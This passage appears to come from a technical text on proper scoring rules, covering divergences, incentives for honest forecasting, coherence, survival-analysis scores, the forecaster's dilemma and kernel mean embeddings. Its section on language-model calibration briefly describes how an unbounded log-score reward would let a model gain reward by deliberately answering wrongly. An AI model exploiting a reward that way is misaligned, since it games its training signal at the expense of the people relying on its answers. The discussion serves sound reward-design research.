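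The curvature of the entropy determines how heavily a rule punishes errors in each part of the scale. If w(c) = −H″(c), then, up to additions that depend only on the outcome,

S(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − c)w(c) dc over c from p to 1, and S(p, 0) = ∫ c w(c) dc over c from 0 to p.

This is a smooth case of a representation that Schervish published in 1989. It expresses the score as a weighted combination of umbrella decisions. Each decision has a threshold c above which acting is the better choice, and w(c) is the weight on that threshold. As Gneiting and Raftery note, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. The weight for the new score is 6c.

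For densities, Waghmare and Ziegel describe a similar recipe. Choose a differentiable concave function f of a single number and let the entropy be ∫ f(p(x)) dx. The theorem then gives the score

S(P, y) = f′(p(y)) + ∫ [f(p(x)) − p(x)f′(p(x))] dx.

With f(u) = −u log u, the integral equals 1 and cancels the −1 in f′, which leaves −log p(y). Choosing f(u) = −u² gives the quadratic score.

### Familiar entropies and divergences

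In the table, P and Q have densities p and q and CDFs F and G, and the length of a density is the square root of the integral of its square.

| Score | Entropy H(Q) | Divergence d(P, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, for rain | q(1 − q) | (p − q)² |
| Brier's original, for categories | 1 − Σ qᵢ² | Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² |
| Logarithmic | −∫ q log q (Shannon entropy) | ∫ q log(q/p) (Kullback-Leibler divergence) |
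| Quadratic | −∫ q² | ∫ (p − q)² |
| Spherical | minus the length of q | length of q times (1 − cosine of the angle between p and q) |
| CRPS | ∫ G(1 − G) | ∫ (F − G)² |
| Hyvärinen | −½ ∫ q((log q)′)² | ½ ∫ q((log p)′ − (log q)′)² |

Shannon entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For categories, it is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For densities, it can be negative. For example, a normal density with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees has entropy −0.88. The theorem still applies because it requires only that the entropy be finite and concave.

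The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the order of its arguments. By convention, KL(Q‖P) is an average under its first argument, Q. The divergence d(P, Q) of the log score is therefore KL(Q‖P), where Q is the true distribution.

### Bregman divergences

In 1967 L. M. Bregman introduced a family of divergences for use in optimisation. For a differentiable convex function φ, the Bregman divergence from P to Q is the gap at Q between φ and its tangent at P:

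B(Q, P) = φ(Q) − φ(P) − ⟨∇φ(P), Q − P⟩.

The last term is the slope of φ at P multiplied by the step from P to Q. When φ = −H, the Bregman divergence is the divergence of the score, except that Bregman's notation lists the true distribution first. The loss of 0.01 under the arch is therefore a Bregman divergence, with −q(1 − q) as the convex function.

The correspondence is exact when there are finitely many outcomes and the entropy is smooth. Gneiting and Raftery point out that it does not cover the zero-one score, because that score's entropy has corners. The zero-one score still has a divergence, but the value of the divergence at a corner depends on which supporting line the rule uses.

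Bregman divergences satisfy an identity that resembles the law of cosines. If H is differentiable with gradient h, then for any three distributions

d(P₁, P₃) = d(P₁, P₂) + d(P₂, P₃) − ⟨h(P₂) − h(P₁), P₃ − P₂⟩.

For the Brier score with rain probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1, the last term is the 0.5 by which the triangle inequality fails. When the last term vanishes, the identity has the form of Pythagoras' theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths.

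### Distances that do not come from a proper score

Many familiar distances are not the divergence of any scoring rule, and the definition gives a simple test for this. If d is the divergence of a scoring rule S, then for two forecasts P and P′ the entropy cancels from the difference d(P, Q) − d(P′, Q), leaving S(P, Q) − S(P′, Q). When these values are finite, the difference must be linear in the true distribution Q, because it is an average over outcomes drawn from Q.

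If a divergence comes from a scoring rule, the difference between its values for two forecasts, p and p′, must be linear in the true probability q. For rain, the squared difference meets this condition because (p − q)² − (p′ − q)² contains no q² term. Total variation, |p − q|, does not meet it. With forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, the difference is −0.6 for every q up to 0.2, then rises to 0.6 at q = 0.8 and stays there. Savage's 1971 paper includes a related condition that a symmetric score divergence for two outcomes must be a multiple of (p − q)².

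A distance that fails the test may still rank forecasts in the same order as a proper score. For example, if one rain forecast is closer to the truth than another under |p − q|, it is also closer under (p − q)². For densities, however, a 1985 result by Nau implies, according to Gneiting and Raftery, that no proper scoring rule ranks forecasts in the same order as total variation or the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of densities.

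Total variation belongs to the f-divergences, a large family with the form

Σ pᵢ f(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The choice f(x) = ½|x − 1| gives total variation, and f(x) = x log x gives KL(Q‖P). The family also includes the squared Hellinger distance and the chi-squared divergence. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, proved that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, up to a constant factor, is the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence. Csiszár had obtained such a result in 1991 in a different setting, and later proofs required at least three outcomes. The new proof also covers two.

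Two outcomes are in fact enough to see why the result holds. Suppose that f is differentiable and that an f-divergence equals the Bregman divergence of φ = −H. Differentiating both expressions with respect to the true chance q gives

φ′(q) − φ′(p) = f′(q/p) − f′((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If q = xp and p shrinks to zero with x fixed, the right-hand side tends to g(x) = f′(x) − f′(1). A change by a factor xy is a change by y followed by a change by x, so the left-hand side gives g(xy) = g(x) + g(y). Since f is convex, g is nondecreasing, and the only such solutions of this equation are multiples of the logarithm. Integrating f′ shows that f(x) is a multiple of x log x plus a multiple of x − 1. The x − 1 term adds nothing to the divergence because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

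This uniqueness matters when categories are merged. Suppose the true probabilities of three categories are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the forecast is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The squared distance between them is 0.06. If we merge the first two categories, it rises to 0.08, although the merged data are less detailed. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.081 both before and after. The ratio of true to forecast probability is 1.5 in both of the first two categories, so knowing which of them occurred does not help to tell the two distributions apart. Jiao and colleagues proved that with three or more outcomes, multiples of the Kullback-Leibler divergence are the only Bregman divergences that never increase when data are condensed without losing information that helps tell the distributions apart. With two outcomes, every Bregman divergence that treats the outcomes symmetrically has this property.

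Transforming a score divergence usually produces something that is not a score divergence, even if the transformation preserves the order of the forecasts. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) gives the square of the Kullback-Leibler divergence as an example of a divergence that is not Bregman. Likewise, |p − q| is the square root of a score divergence but is not one itself.

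### When a sample stands in for the truth

All these distances are zero when the forecast P equals Q, but in practice we know Q only through observations y₁, …, y_k, so we measure the distance from P to their empirical distribution, Q̂. If the distance does not come from a score, a forecast other than Q may then have the smallest distance on average. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, call a divergence k-proper if, with k independent observations from Q, no forecast has a smaller expected distance to Q̂ than Q itself.

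Every score divergence that takes finite values on empirical distributions is k-proper for every k. The reason is that d(P, Q̂) = S(P, Q̂) − H(Q̂), and the forecast affects only S(P, Q̂), which is its average score on the observations and has expectation S(P, Q). The expected divergence is therefore

d(P, Q) + H(Q) − E[H(Q̂)].

The last two terms are the same for all forecasts, and for the Brier score they sum to q(1 − q)/k. With ten days of data and a true chance of 0.7, the honest forecast has an expected divergence of 0.021 and a forecast of 0.6 has 0.031. The difference is 0.01, the same as it would be without sampling error.

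The Wasserstein distance does not have this property. In its simplest form it is the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one distribution into another, and on the real line it equals ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx. Engineers have proposed it for checking simulations, as the "area validation metric". It favours forecasts that are too narrow. Suppose outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1 and we have one observation. The expected distance from the observation is 1/3 for the true distribution but 1/4 for a point mass at 1/2. In simulations by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, k equally spaced point masses did better than the true distribution for every k up to 25.

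With a single observation y, the Wasserstein distance is the average of |x − y| over draws x from the forecast. The CRPS subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, which makes it proper. Under the CRPS, the uniform forecast has an expected score of 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, while the point mass still has 1/4. The version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances has the same flaw. For one observation, its square is the squared error of the forecast mean plus the forecast variance, which is the improper criterion from the temperature example.

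The Hellinger distance, which a climate scientist had recommended for evaluating models, also fails, because a wrong forecast can have a smaller expected distance from the data than the true one. If the true chance of an event is 0.25 and we have one observation, the expected distance is 0.451 for a forecast of 0.25, 0.377 for a forecast of 0.10, and 0.25 for a forecast of 0. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that 0.10 also beat the true forecast with 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two CDFs, fails in the same way. For one observation drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the distance averages 3/4 for the true distribution but is always 1/2 for a forecast split equally between 0 and 1. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues add that this failure matters for ranking models but may not matter for hypothesis tests, where the distance is only a test statistic.

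These failures fade as the sample grows. The Wasserstein, Hellinger (for categories) and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are all asymptotically proper, meaning that with infinitely many observations, no forecast has a smaller expected distance than the truth. But it is hard to know when a sample is large enough. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compared 15 climate models with records of the yearly maximum temperature in Europe from 1961 to 1990. They had only 30 values in each of 154 grid boxes, not far above the 25 at which the expected Wasserstein distance in the uniform example was still smaller for the wrong forecast than for the truth. They instead used the divergence of the CRPS, which does not require a large sample. By that measure, three of the models were about as close to the two observational datasets as the datasets were to each other.

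## Why propriety matters when forecasters are compared

A human forecaster, unlike a climate model, can change her forecast to suit the way it will be judged. A strictly proper score gives her no reason to do so if she cares only about her expected score. But risk aversion, a prize for first place, or some kinds of stake in the outcome can make a false report more attractive.

### When honesty pays

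Economists usually turn scores into payments, so that higher is better. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an investor who pays an analyst 100[1 − (r − y)²] for reporting a chance r that a project will succeed, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the analyst believes the chance is 0.75, an honest report pays 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers it. Milder risk aversion distorts the report less. For example, an analyst who values a payment by its square root does best to report about 0.7.

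An investor who knows how the analyst values money can correct for this. In the square-root example, he can pay the square of a proper score, because taking the square root gives back the score. Without that knowledge, he can learn little from fixed payments. Liu and Saona studied rules that keep the analyst honest at every level of risk aversion within a standard family of preferences. Apart from rules that ignore the report, these are essentially the zero-one score turned into a payment, so the investor learns only whether her belief is above or below 0.5.

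A lottery solves this problem. In Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), the forecaster wins a large prize if her penalty is below a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. If the penalty is the Brier score and the random number is uniform between 0 and 1, her chance of the large prize is 1 − (p − y)². She wants this chance to be as high as possible whatever her attitude to risk, so she should report honestly.

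In experiments, many people do not report their beliefs truthfully. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found error rates above 40% when participants had clear information about the lottery's incentives, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. The false reports were too cautious. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numerical details of those incentives, so a rule that is proper in theory may still distort what people report.

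Prizes for the top places cause a different problem, because they can reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the forecaster at 0.8 wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest for predicting US college basketball games, said that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

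Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly best if it picks the winner without using chance. Such a contest has finitely many possible results but infinitely many possible reports, so some false report must do as well as the honest one. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each wins with probability one half plus half the amount by which her Brier score beats her rival's. In the example, the forecaster at 0.8 expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 0.95. The winner of a single lottery is almost random, but with many independent events the organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The probability that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize then approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

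The last condition is that money is worth the same to the forecaster whatever the outcome, which *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) calls state-independence. Owning an umbrella shop does not by itself give a risk-neutral forecaster a reason to lie, because her profit from rain is the same whatever she reports. But suppose a farmer values money twice as much in dry weather and thinks the chance of rain is 0.7. She minimises 0.7(1 − p)² + 2 × 0.3p², where p is her report, and so reports about 0.54. Paying her by lottery does not help, because the prize is also worth more to her in dry weather.

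Even if all these conditions hold, an honest forecaster may be poorly informed. Suppose the analyst starts with a belief of 0.5, and research would move it to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. Under the investor's rule, research raises her expected payment from 75 to 81.25, so she does it only if it costs less than 6.25. If the investor instead pays 100 when the outcome she called more likely occurs and nothing otherwise, research raises her expected payment from 50 to 75. According to Liu and Saona, earlier work found that such rules give a risk-neutral analyst the strongest incentive to do research when payments have fixed limits. The rule that best encourages research may therefore be a poor way to learn the exact probability.

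### Ranking forecasters and fitting models

Propriety also matters when nobody is trying to manipulate the score. Let X be the information forecasters have on a given day, such as this morning's air pressure. Waghmare and Ziegel show that a score is strictly proper exactly when, for any X and any relationship between X and the outcome, only a forecaster who always reports the true distribution of the outcome given X gets the lowest expected score. If the score is strictly proper, that distribution alone has the lowest expected score for each value of X, and therefore also on average. Conversely, when X is constant, the condition reduces to the definition of strict propriety.

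Over many independent days, average scores approach their expected values, so the forecaster who makes perfect use of the information eventually has the best average score. If the true chance of rain is always 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has a better average Brier score than one of 0.6 whenever it rains on more than 65% of days. This happens with a probability of about 84% over 100 days and more than 99.9% over 1,000 days.

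Statisticians use the same property to fit models, by choosing the parameters with the lowest average score on the data. If the model includes the true distribution, then under suitable regularity conditions the estimates approach the true parameters as the data grow, because the expected score has its only minimum there. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood. If it rained on 70 of 100 days, minimizing the average Brier or log score gives an estimated rain probability of 0.7, while minimizing the absolute error gives 1.

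### Forecasts that contradict themselves

A forecaster who gives probabilities for several events may contradict herself. Suppose she gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. Her total Brier score for the two events is then 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. A forecast of 0.5 for each has a lower, and therefore better, total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases.

A forecast is coherent if its numbers all come from a single probability distribution. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast gets a lower penalty whatever happens. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every case. The theorem covers finitely many events and assumes that the score is strictly proper and continuous and that the penalty is the sum of the scores for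 the separate events.

The proof is geometric. We can write the outcome as the point (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it does not. The coherent forecasts form the line segment between these points. The nearest point on the segment to the forecast (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end of the segment is 0.50 + 0.02, so moving to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the penalty by 0.02 whether or not it rains. For other scores, Bregman divergences replace squared distances and Pythagoras' theorem becomes an inequality, so moving to the nearest coherent forecast lowers the penalty by at least the divergence between the two forecasts.

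A coherent forecast has no such rival. If another forecast's penalty were never higher than the coherent forecast's, its expected penalty would also be no higher under the distribution that the coherent forecast came from, which contradicts strict propriety.

The theorem fails for the absolute error, under which the forecast of 0.6 and 0.6 has a penalty of 1 whether or not it rains. A coherent forecast of p and 1 − p has a penalty of 2(1 − p) if it rains and 2p if it does not, and these cannot both be less than 1. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) reports that later work extended the theorem to penalties that are not sums. He also replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that this condition is optimal.

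Predd and colleagues regard their theorem as a partial vindication of probability. It guarantees that some coherent forecast does better than any given incoherent one, but not that every coherent forecast does. If it rains, an incoherent forecast of 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for no rain has a penalty of 0.05. A coherent forecast of 0.85 and 0.15 has a slightly lower penalty of 0.045, but a coherent forecast of 0.1 and 0.9 has a much higher penalty of 1.62.

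### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

We can split the mean of a proper score into three parts that show why a forecaster did badly. Let C be the distribution of outcomes on the days when the forecaster issued the forecast P, and let M be the overall distribution of outcomes. For example, if it rains on 50% of the days when she says 30%, then P is 30% rain and C is 50% rain.

On the days with forecast P, the expected score is H(C) + d(P, C), the entropy plus the divergence. If she had instead forecast M every day, the expected score on those days would be H(C) + d(M, C). Her average score under this constant forecast would be H(M), because the distributions C average out to M. So the average of H(C) is H(M) minus the average of d(M, C). If all these quantities are finite, then

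mean score = average of d(P, C) − average of d(M, C) + H(M).

The first term is miscalibration, the loss from saying 30% when it rains half the time. The second is discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separate days with different chances of rain. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the weather.

Suppose half of all days are "wet", with a 0.9 chance of rain, and the other half are "dry", with a 0.3 chance. Then it rains on 60% of days, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

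| Forecast on wet and dry days | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.510 |

A constant forecast of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days are wetter. The forecaster who says 0.3 on wet days and 0.9 on dry ones separates the days perfectly, but has the worst score because her probabilities are reversed. Anyone who noticed the reversal could turn her forecasts into the best in the table.

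If the score is improper, the miscalibration term can be negative. Under the absolute error, the honest forecaster scores 0.30 on average, while one who says 1 on wet days and 0 on dry days scores 0.20. Estimating the three terms requires enough days with the same or similar forecasts. If a forecaster never repeats a forecast and we treat each one separately, the estimated chance of rain for each is 0 or 1, and she appears to discriminate perfectly.

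### Teaching a language model to state its confidence

Reinforcement learning changes a language model to increase its average reward, so the reward acts much like a payment to a forecaster. Developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores the model's stated confidence, so it provides no reason to state that confidence honestly. It also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer earns the same reward as no answer.

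Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier score from the reward. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence is therefore q = p. The expected reward is then p², so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct.

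The log score would not work here because it is unbounded. An answer given with an honest confidence of 0.5 would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would earn 0. The model could therefore increase its reward by deliberately giving wrong answers.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence. Adding the Brier term to the reward for correctness lowered this error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to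 62.1%. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the Brier term lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

The improvement was smaller on six other question sets the model had not trained on. Average calibration error there was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the Brier term.

Calibration error is not a strictly proper score, since a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.621 would have zero error if 62.1% of its answers were correct. The mean Brier score is better evidence, and on the original task it was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with the Brier term. Most of this difference comes from calibration. A constant confidence of 0.621 would have a Brier score of 0.235, and the model trained with the Brier term improved on that by only about 0.025 by distinguishing its right answers from its wrong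 ones.

### Improper scores in survival analysis

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event such as a patient's death. Many patients are still alive when a study ends, so researchers know only that these patients lived at least that long. Statisticians call such data right-censored. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proved that several common scores for these data are improper.

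One is the survival-CRPS, whose inventors claimed that it was proper. It equals the ordinary CRPS for patients who die during the study, but for patients still alive when the study ends, it penalises only the forecast probability of death before then. Suppose that half of all patients die after one year and half after ten years, and that the study lasts five years. The true forecast scores 2.25 for patients who die during the study and 1 for the others, or 1.625 on average. A false forecast that moves the later deaths from year ten to year five scores 1 for everyone. A model trained on this score therefore learns to predict too many deaths by the end of the study.

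Rindt and colleagues constructed examples in which false distributions scored much better than the true ones. One false distribution had a survival-CRPS, where lower is better, of 1.646, compared with 3.884 for the true distribution. Another had a higher time-dependent concordance than the true distribution, 0.749 against 0.541. Concordance measures how often a model gives a lower chance of survival to the patient who dies first, so higher is better.

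The usual Brier score for censored data is proper if the time patients leave the study is unrelated to their characteristics and the analyst knows the distribution of these times. It can be improper if, for example, older patients tend to leave earlier and the analyst ignores age.

A version of the log score avoids these problems. For patients who die during the study, it uses the forecast density at the time of death. For the rest, it uses the forecast probability of surviving at least as long as they were observed. Rindt and colleagues proved that this score is proper if leaving the study is unrelated to the time of death among patients with the same characteristics. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other scores by censoring the forecast in the same way as the data before scoring it. In the five-year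 study, the resulting CRPS ignores everything after year five, so the true and false forecasts both score 1. The tie is unavoidable because the study contains no information about later deaths.

In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims. This figure covers every kind of mismatch, not only improper scores. The most common measures were versions of concordance, which reflects only how well a model ranks patients, so doubling every predicted survival time would not change it.

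### The forecaster's dilemma

Even a proper score misleads if people look at it only after certain outcomes. In 2009 an earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people, and a court later convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public. The Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and measured its effect in a simulation.

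Each of the 10,000 outcomes was the sum of a signal with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster saw the signal and issued the correct distribution given that signal. The unconditional forecaster did not see it and always issued the overall distribution of outcomes. The extremist saw the signal but added 2.5 to the centre of the correct forecast, a shift of 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

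| Forecaster | Mean CRPS, all outcomes | Mean CRPS, outcomes above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist was by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. The ranking reversed in the same way under the log score. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster stays ahead even on extreme outcomes if the signal is strong enough, so the dilemma mainly affects events that are hard to predict.

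The cause is the same as in the farmer's case. If we multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the best forecast density becomes proportional to w(y)q(y) instead of equal to q(y). Suppose the chance of rain is 0.2 and rainy days count ten times as much as dry ones. The best forecast for the chance of rain is then 2/(2 + 0.8), or about 0.71. If only rainy days count, the best forecast is 1.

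The problem also arises in everyday business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether the forecast was good. Looking only at such days makes even a well-calibrated forecast seem too low. The shop can avoid this bias if it selects days by the forecast, for example by checking all the days on which the forecaster predicted very high demand. Some proper scores also give extremes more weight without encouraging exaggeration.

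### When proper scores disagree

Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution gets a better expected score than any other forecast, but it does not determine how the other forecasts rank. Suppose that the true chance of rain is 0.1, and that one forecaster always says 0.01 and another always says 0.25.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
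| 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.470 | −0.901 |
| 0.10 (true) | 0.090 | 0.325 | −0.906 |
| 0.25 | 0.113 | 0.398 | −0.885 |

The forecast of 0.01 is better under the Brier and spherical scores, while 0.25 is better under the log score, which heavily penalizes a forecaster when an event she had nearly ruled out occurs. These are expected scores, so more data would only make the disagreement clearer.

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) showed that all proper scores rank two forecasters the same way when one has all the other's information, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. To see why, suppose that Beth knows everything Ann knows and that their forecasts are P_B and P_A. Given Beth's information, outcomes follow P_B, so Ann's expected score is the average of S(P_A, P_B) and Beth's is the average of S(P_B, P_B). If S is proper, Beth's expected score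 cannot be higher than Ann's.

If neither forecaster's information includes the other's, different proper scores can rank them differently even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Ann can tell apart two equally common kinds of day, one with a 0.3 chance of rain and the other with a 0.7 chance. Beth can identify one day in eight as certain to be dry, and forecasts a 4/7 chance of rain on the rest. Ann has the better expected Brier score (0.210 versus Beth's 0.214), but Beth has the better expected log score (0.598 versus Ann's 0.611). Someone who needs a few guaranteed dry days would probably choose Beth, while someone who makes a routine decision every day might choose Ann.

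A similar problem arises when the fitted model is wrong, because different scores then lead to different estimates. Patton considers an outcome that equals x² plus noise, where x is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and a forecaster who fits a straight line. Squared error gives a slope of 2. Two other loss functions, which also have their lowest expected value at the true mean, give slopes of 1 and 4. Each line has the lowest expected loss under its own loss function, so the slopes would still differ with unlimited data.

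Patton found such reversals in real forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff beat those in a survey of professional forecasters, which beat those in a survey of consumers. The rankings changed under loss functions that penalise errors in one direction more heavily, although forecasting the true mean also gives the lowest average loss under these functions. Patton therefore recommends telling forecasters in advance which score will decide the comparison, so that they can fit their imperfect models to it.

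## Kernel mean embeddings and the maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel measures how similar two outcomes are. Averaging these similarities over a distribution turns the distribution into a function. The kernel distance between two distributions, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the distance between their functions. If there are only three possible outcomes, all of this can be computed with a 3 × 3 matrix.

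### A kernel on three outcomes

Suppose tomorrow will be dry, showery or very wet, and we choose these similarities:

| | Dry | Showery | Very wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Showery | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very wet | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A table like this is a kernel if it is symmetric and positive definite. Symmetry means that dry is as similar to showery as showery is to dry. To check positive definiteness, we multiply the entry in row i and column j by cᵢcⱼ and add up all nine products. The total must never be negative, whatever numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃ we choose. Here the total is

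½[c₁² + (c₁ + c₂)² + (c₂ + c₃)² + c₃²],

which cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares.

The table is positive definite exactly when we can assign a vector to each outcome so that the inner products of the vectors are the table's entries. An inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and for vectors of length 1 it is the cosine of the angle between them. In this example, we can use (1, 0, 0) for dry, (0.5, 0.866, 0) for showery and (0, 0.577, 0.816) for very wet. Such an assignment is called a feature map. This one puts dry and showery 60 degrees apart, and dry and very wet 90 degrees apart. If we changed each 0.5 to 0.9, the table would still be symmetric but would no longer be a kernel. Showery would have to lie within 26 degrees of both dry and very wet, which is impossible because those two are 90 degrees apart.

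Instead of a vector, we can assign each outcome x the function k(x, ·), whose values are the entries in its row. For dry weather, this function has the values 1, 0.5 and 0. The weighted sums of the three rows make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. If f = Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, ·) and g = Σ bⱼk(xⱼ, ·), their inner product is

⟨f, g⟩ = Σ aᵢbⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all i and j.

If g = k(x, ·), then ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ = Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, x) = f(x). The inner product of f with k(x, ·) is therefore the value of f at x, which is called the reproducing property.

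The norm of a function, ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩, is its length in this space. The function with the value 1 at all three outcomes is the sum of the first and third rows, and its norm is √2, or about 1.41. The function with values 1, −1 and 1 is the sum of the three rows with weights 3, −4 and 3, and its norm is √10, or about 3.16. Its norm is larger because it takes very different values at similar outcomes.

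### Kernels on any set of outcomes

For an arbitrary set of outcomes, a kernel is a symmetric function k(x, y) that passes the same test for every finite list of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and numbers c₁, …, cₙ:

Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0, summed over all i and j.

Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, call such a function "positive definite". They call it "strictly positive definite" if, for distinct outcomes, the sum is zero only when every cᵢ is zero. Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026), in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method*, call the weaker condition "positive semi-definite" and the strict one "positive definite".

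Expanding a kernel often reveals a feature map. For numbers x and y,

(1 + xy)² = 1 + 2xy + x²y²,

which is the inner product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2y, y²). The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2), requires infinitely many features. It equals exp(−x²/2) exp(−y²/2) exp(xy), and the power series of exp(xy) gives the features exp(−x²/2)xⁿ/√(n!) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. We never have to calculate them, because evaluating the kernel gives their inner product directly. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut the kernel trick.

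In 1950 the mathematician Nachman Aronszajn proved that every kernel has exactly one RKHS. We can construct it from finite weighted sums of the functions k(x, ·), with the same inner product as before, and then add the limits of sequences of such sums. The reproducing property still holds. Since an inner product is at most the product of the two norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), it implies

|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x).

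Two functions that are close in norm are therefore close at every outcome x where k(x, x) is not large. By the same argument, a function's norm limits how fast it can change. Under the Gaussian kernel, a function of norm 1 can change by at most about 0.1 between x = 0 and x = 0.1. According to Liu and colleagues, all functions in the Gaussian RKHS have derivatives of every order, while the Matérn kernels, another common family, generate larger spaces that include rougher functions.

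### The mean embedding

The mean embedding of a distribution P is the function

μ_P(t) = E k(X, t), where X is a draw from P.

The kernel mean embedding of P, evaluated at t, is the average similarity between t and a draw from P. If a weather forecast gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to dry, showery and very wet, its embedding has the values 0.65, 0.65 and 0.35 at those outcomes. The embedding of a point mass at x is k(x, ·).

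The mean embedding is useful because it turns expectations into inner products. For every f in the RKHS,

E f(X) = ⟨f, μ_P⟩.

For a distribution on finitely many outcomes, this follows from averaging the reproducing property. In general, we need to know that the embedding exists, and a sufficient condition is that E √k(X, X) is finite. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2010), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, prove this as follows. By the bound on |f(x)|,

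|E f(X)| ≤ E |f(X)| ≤ ‖f‖ E √k(X, X).

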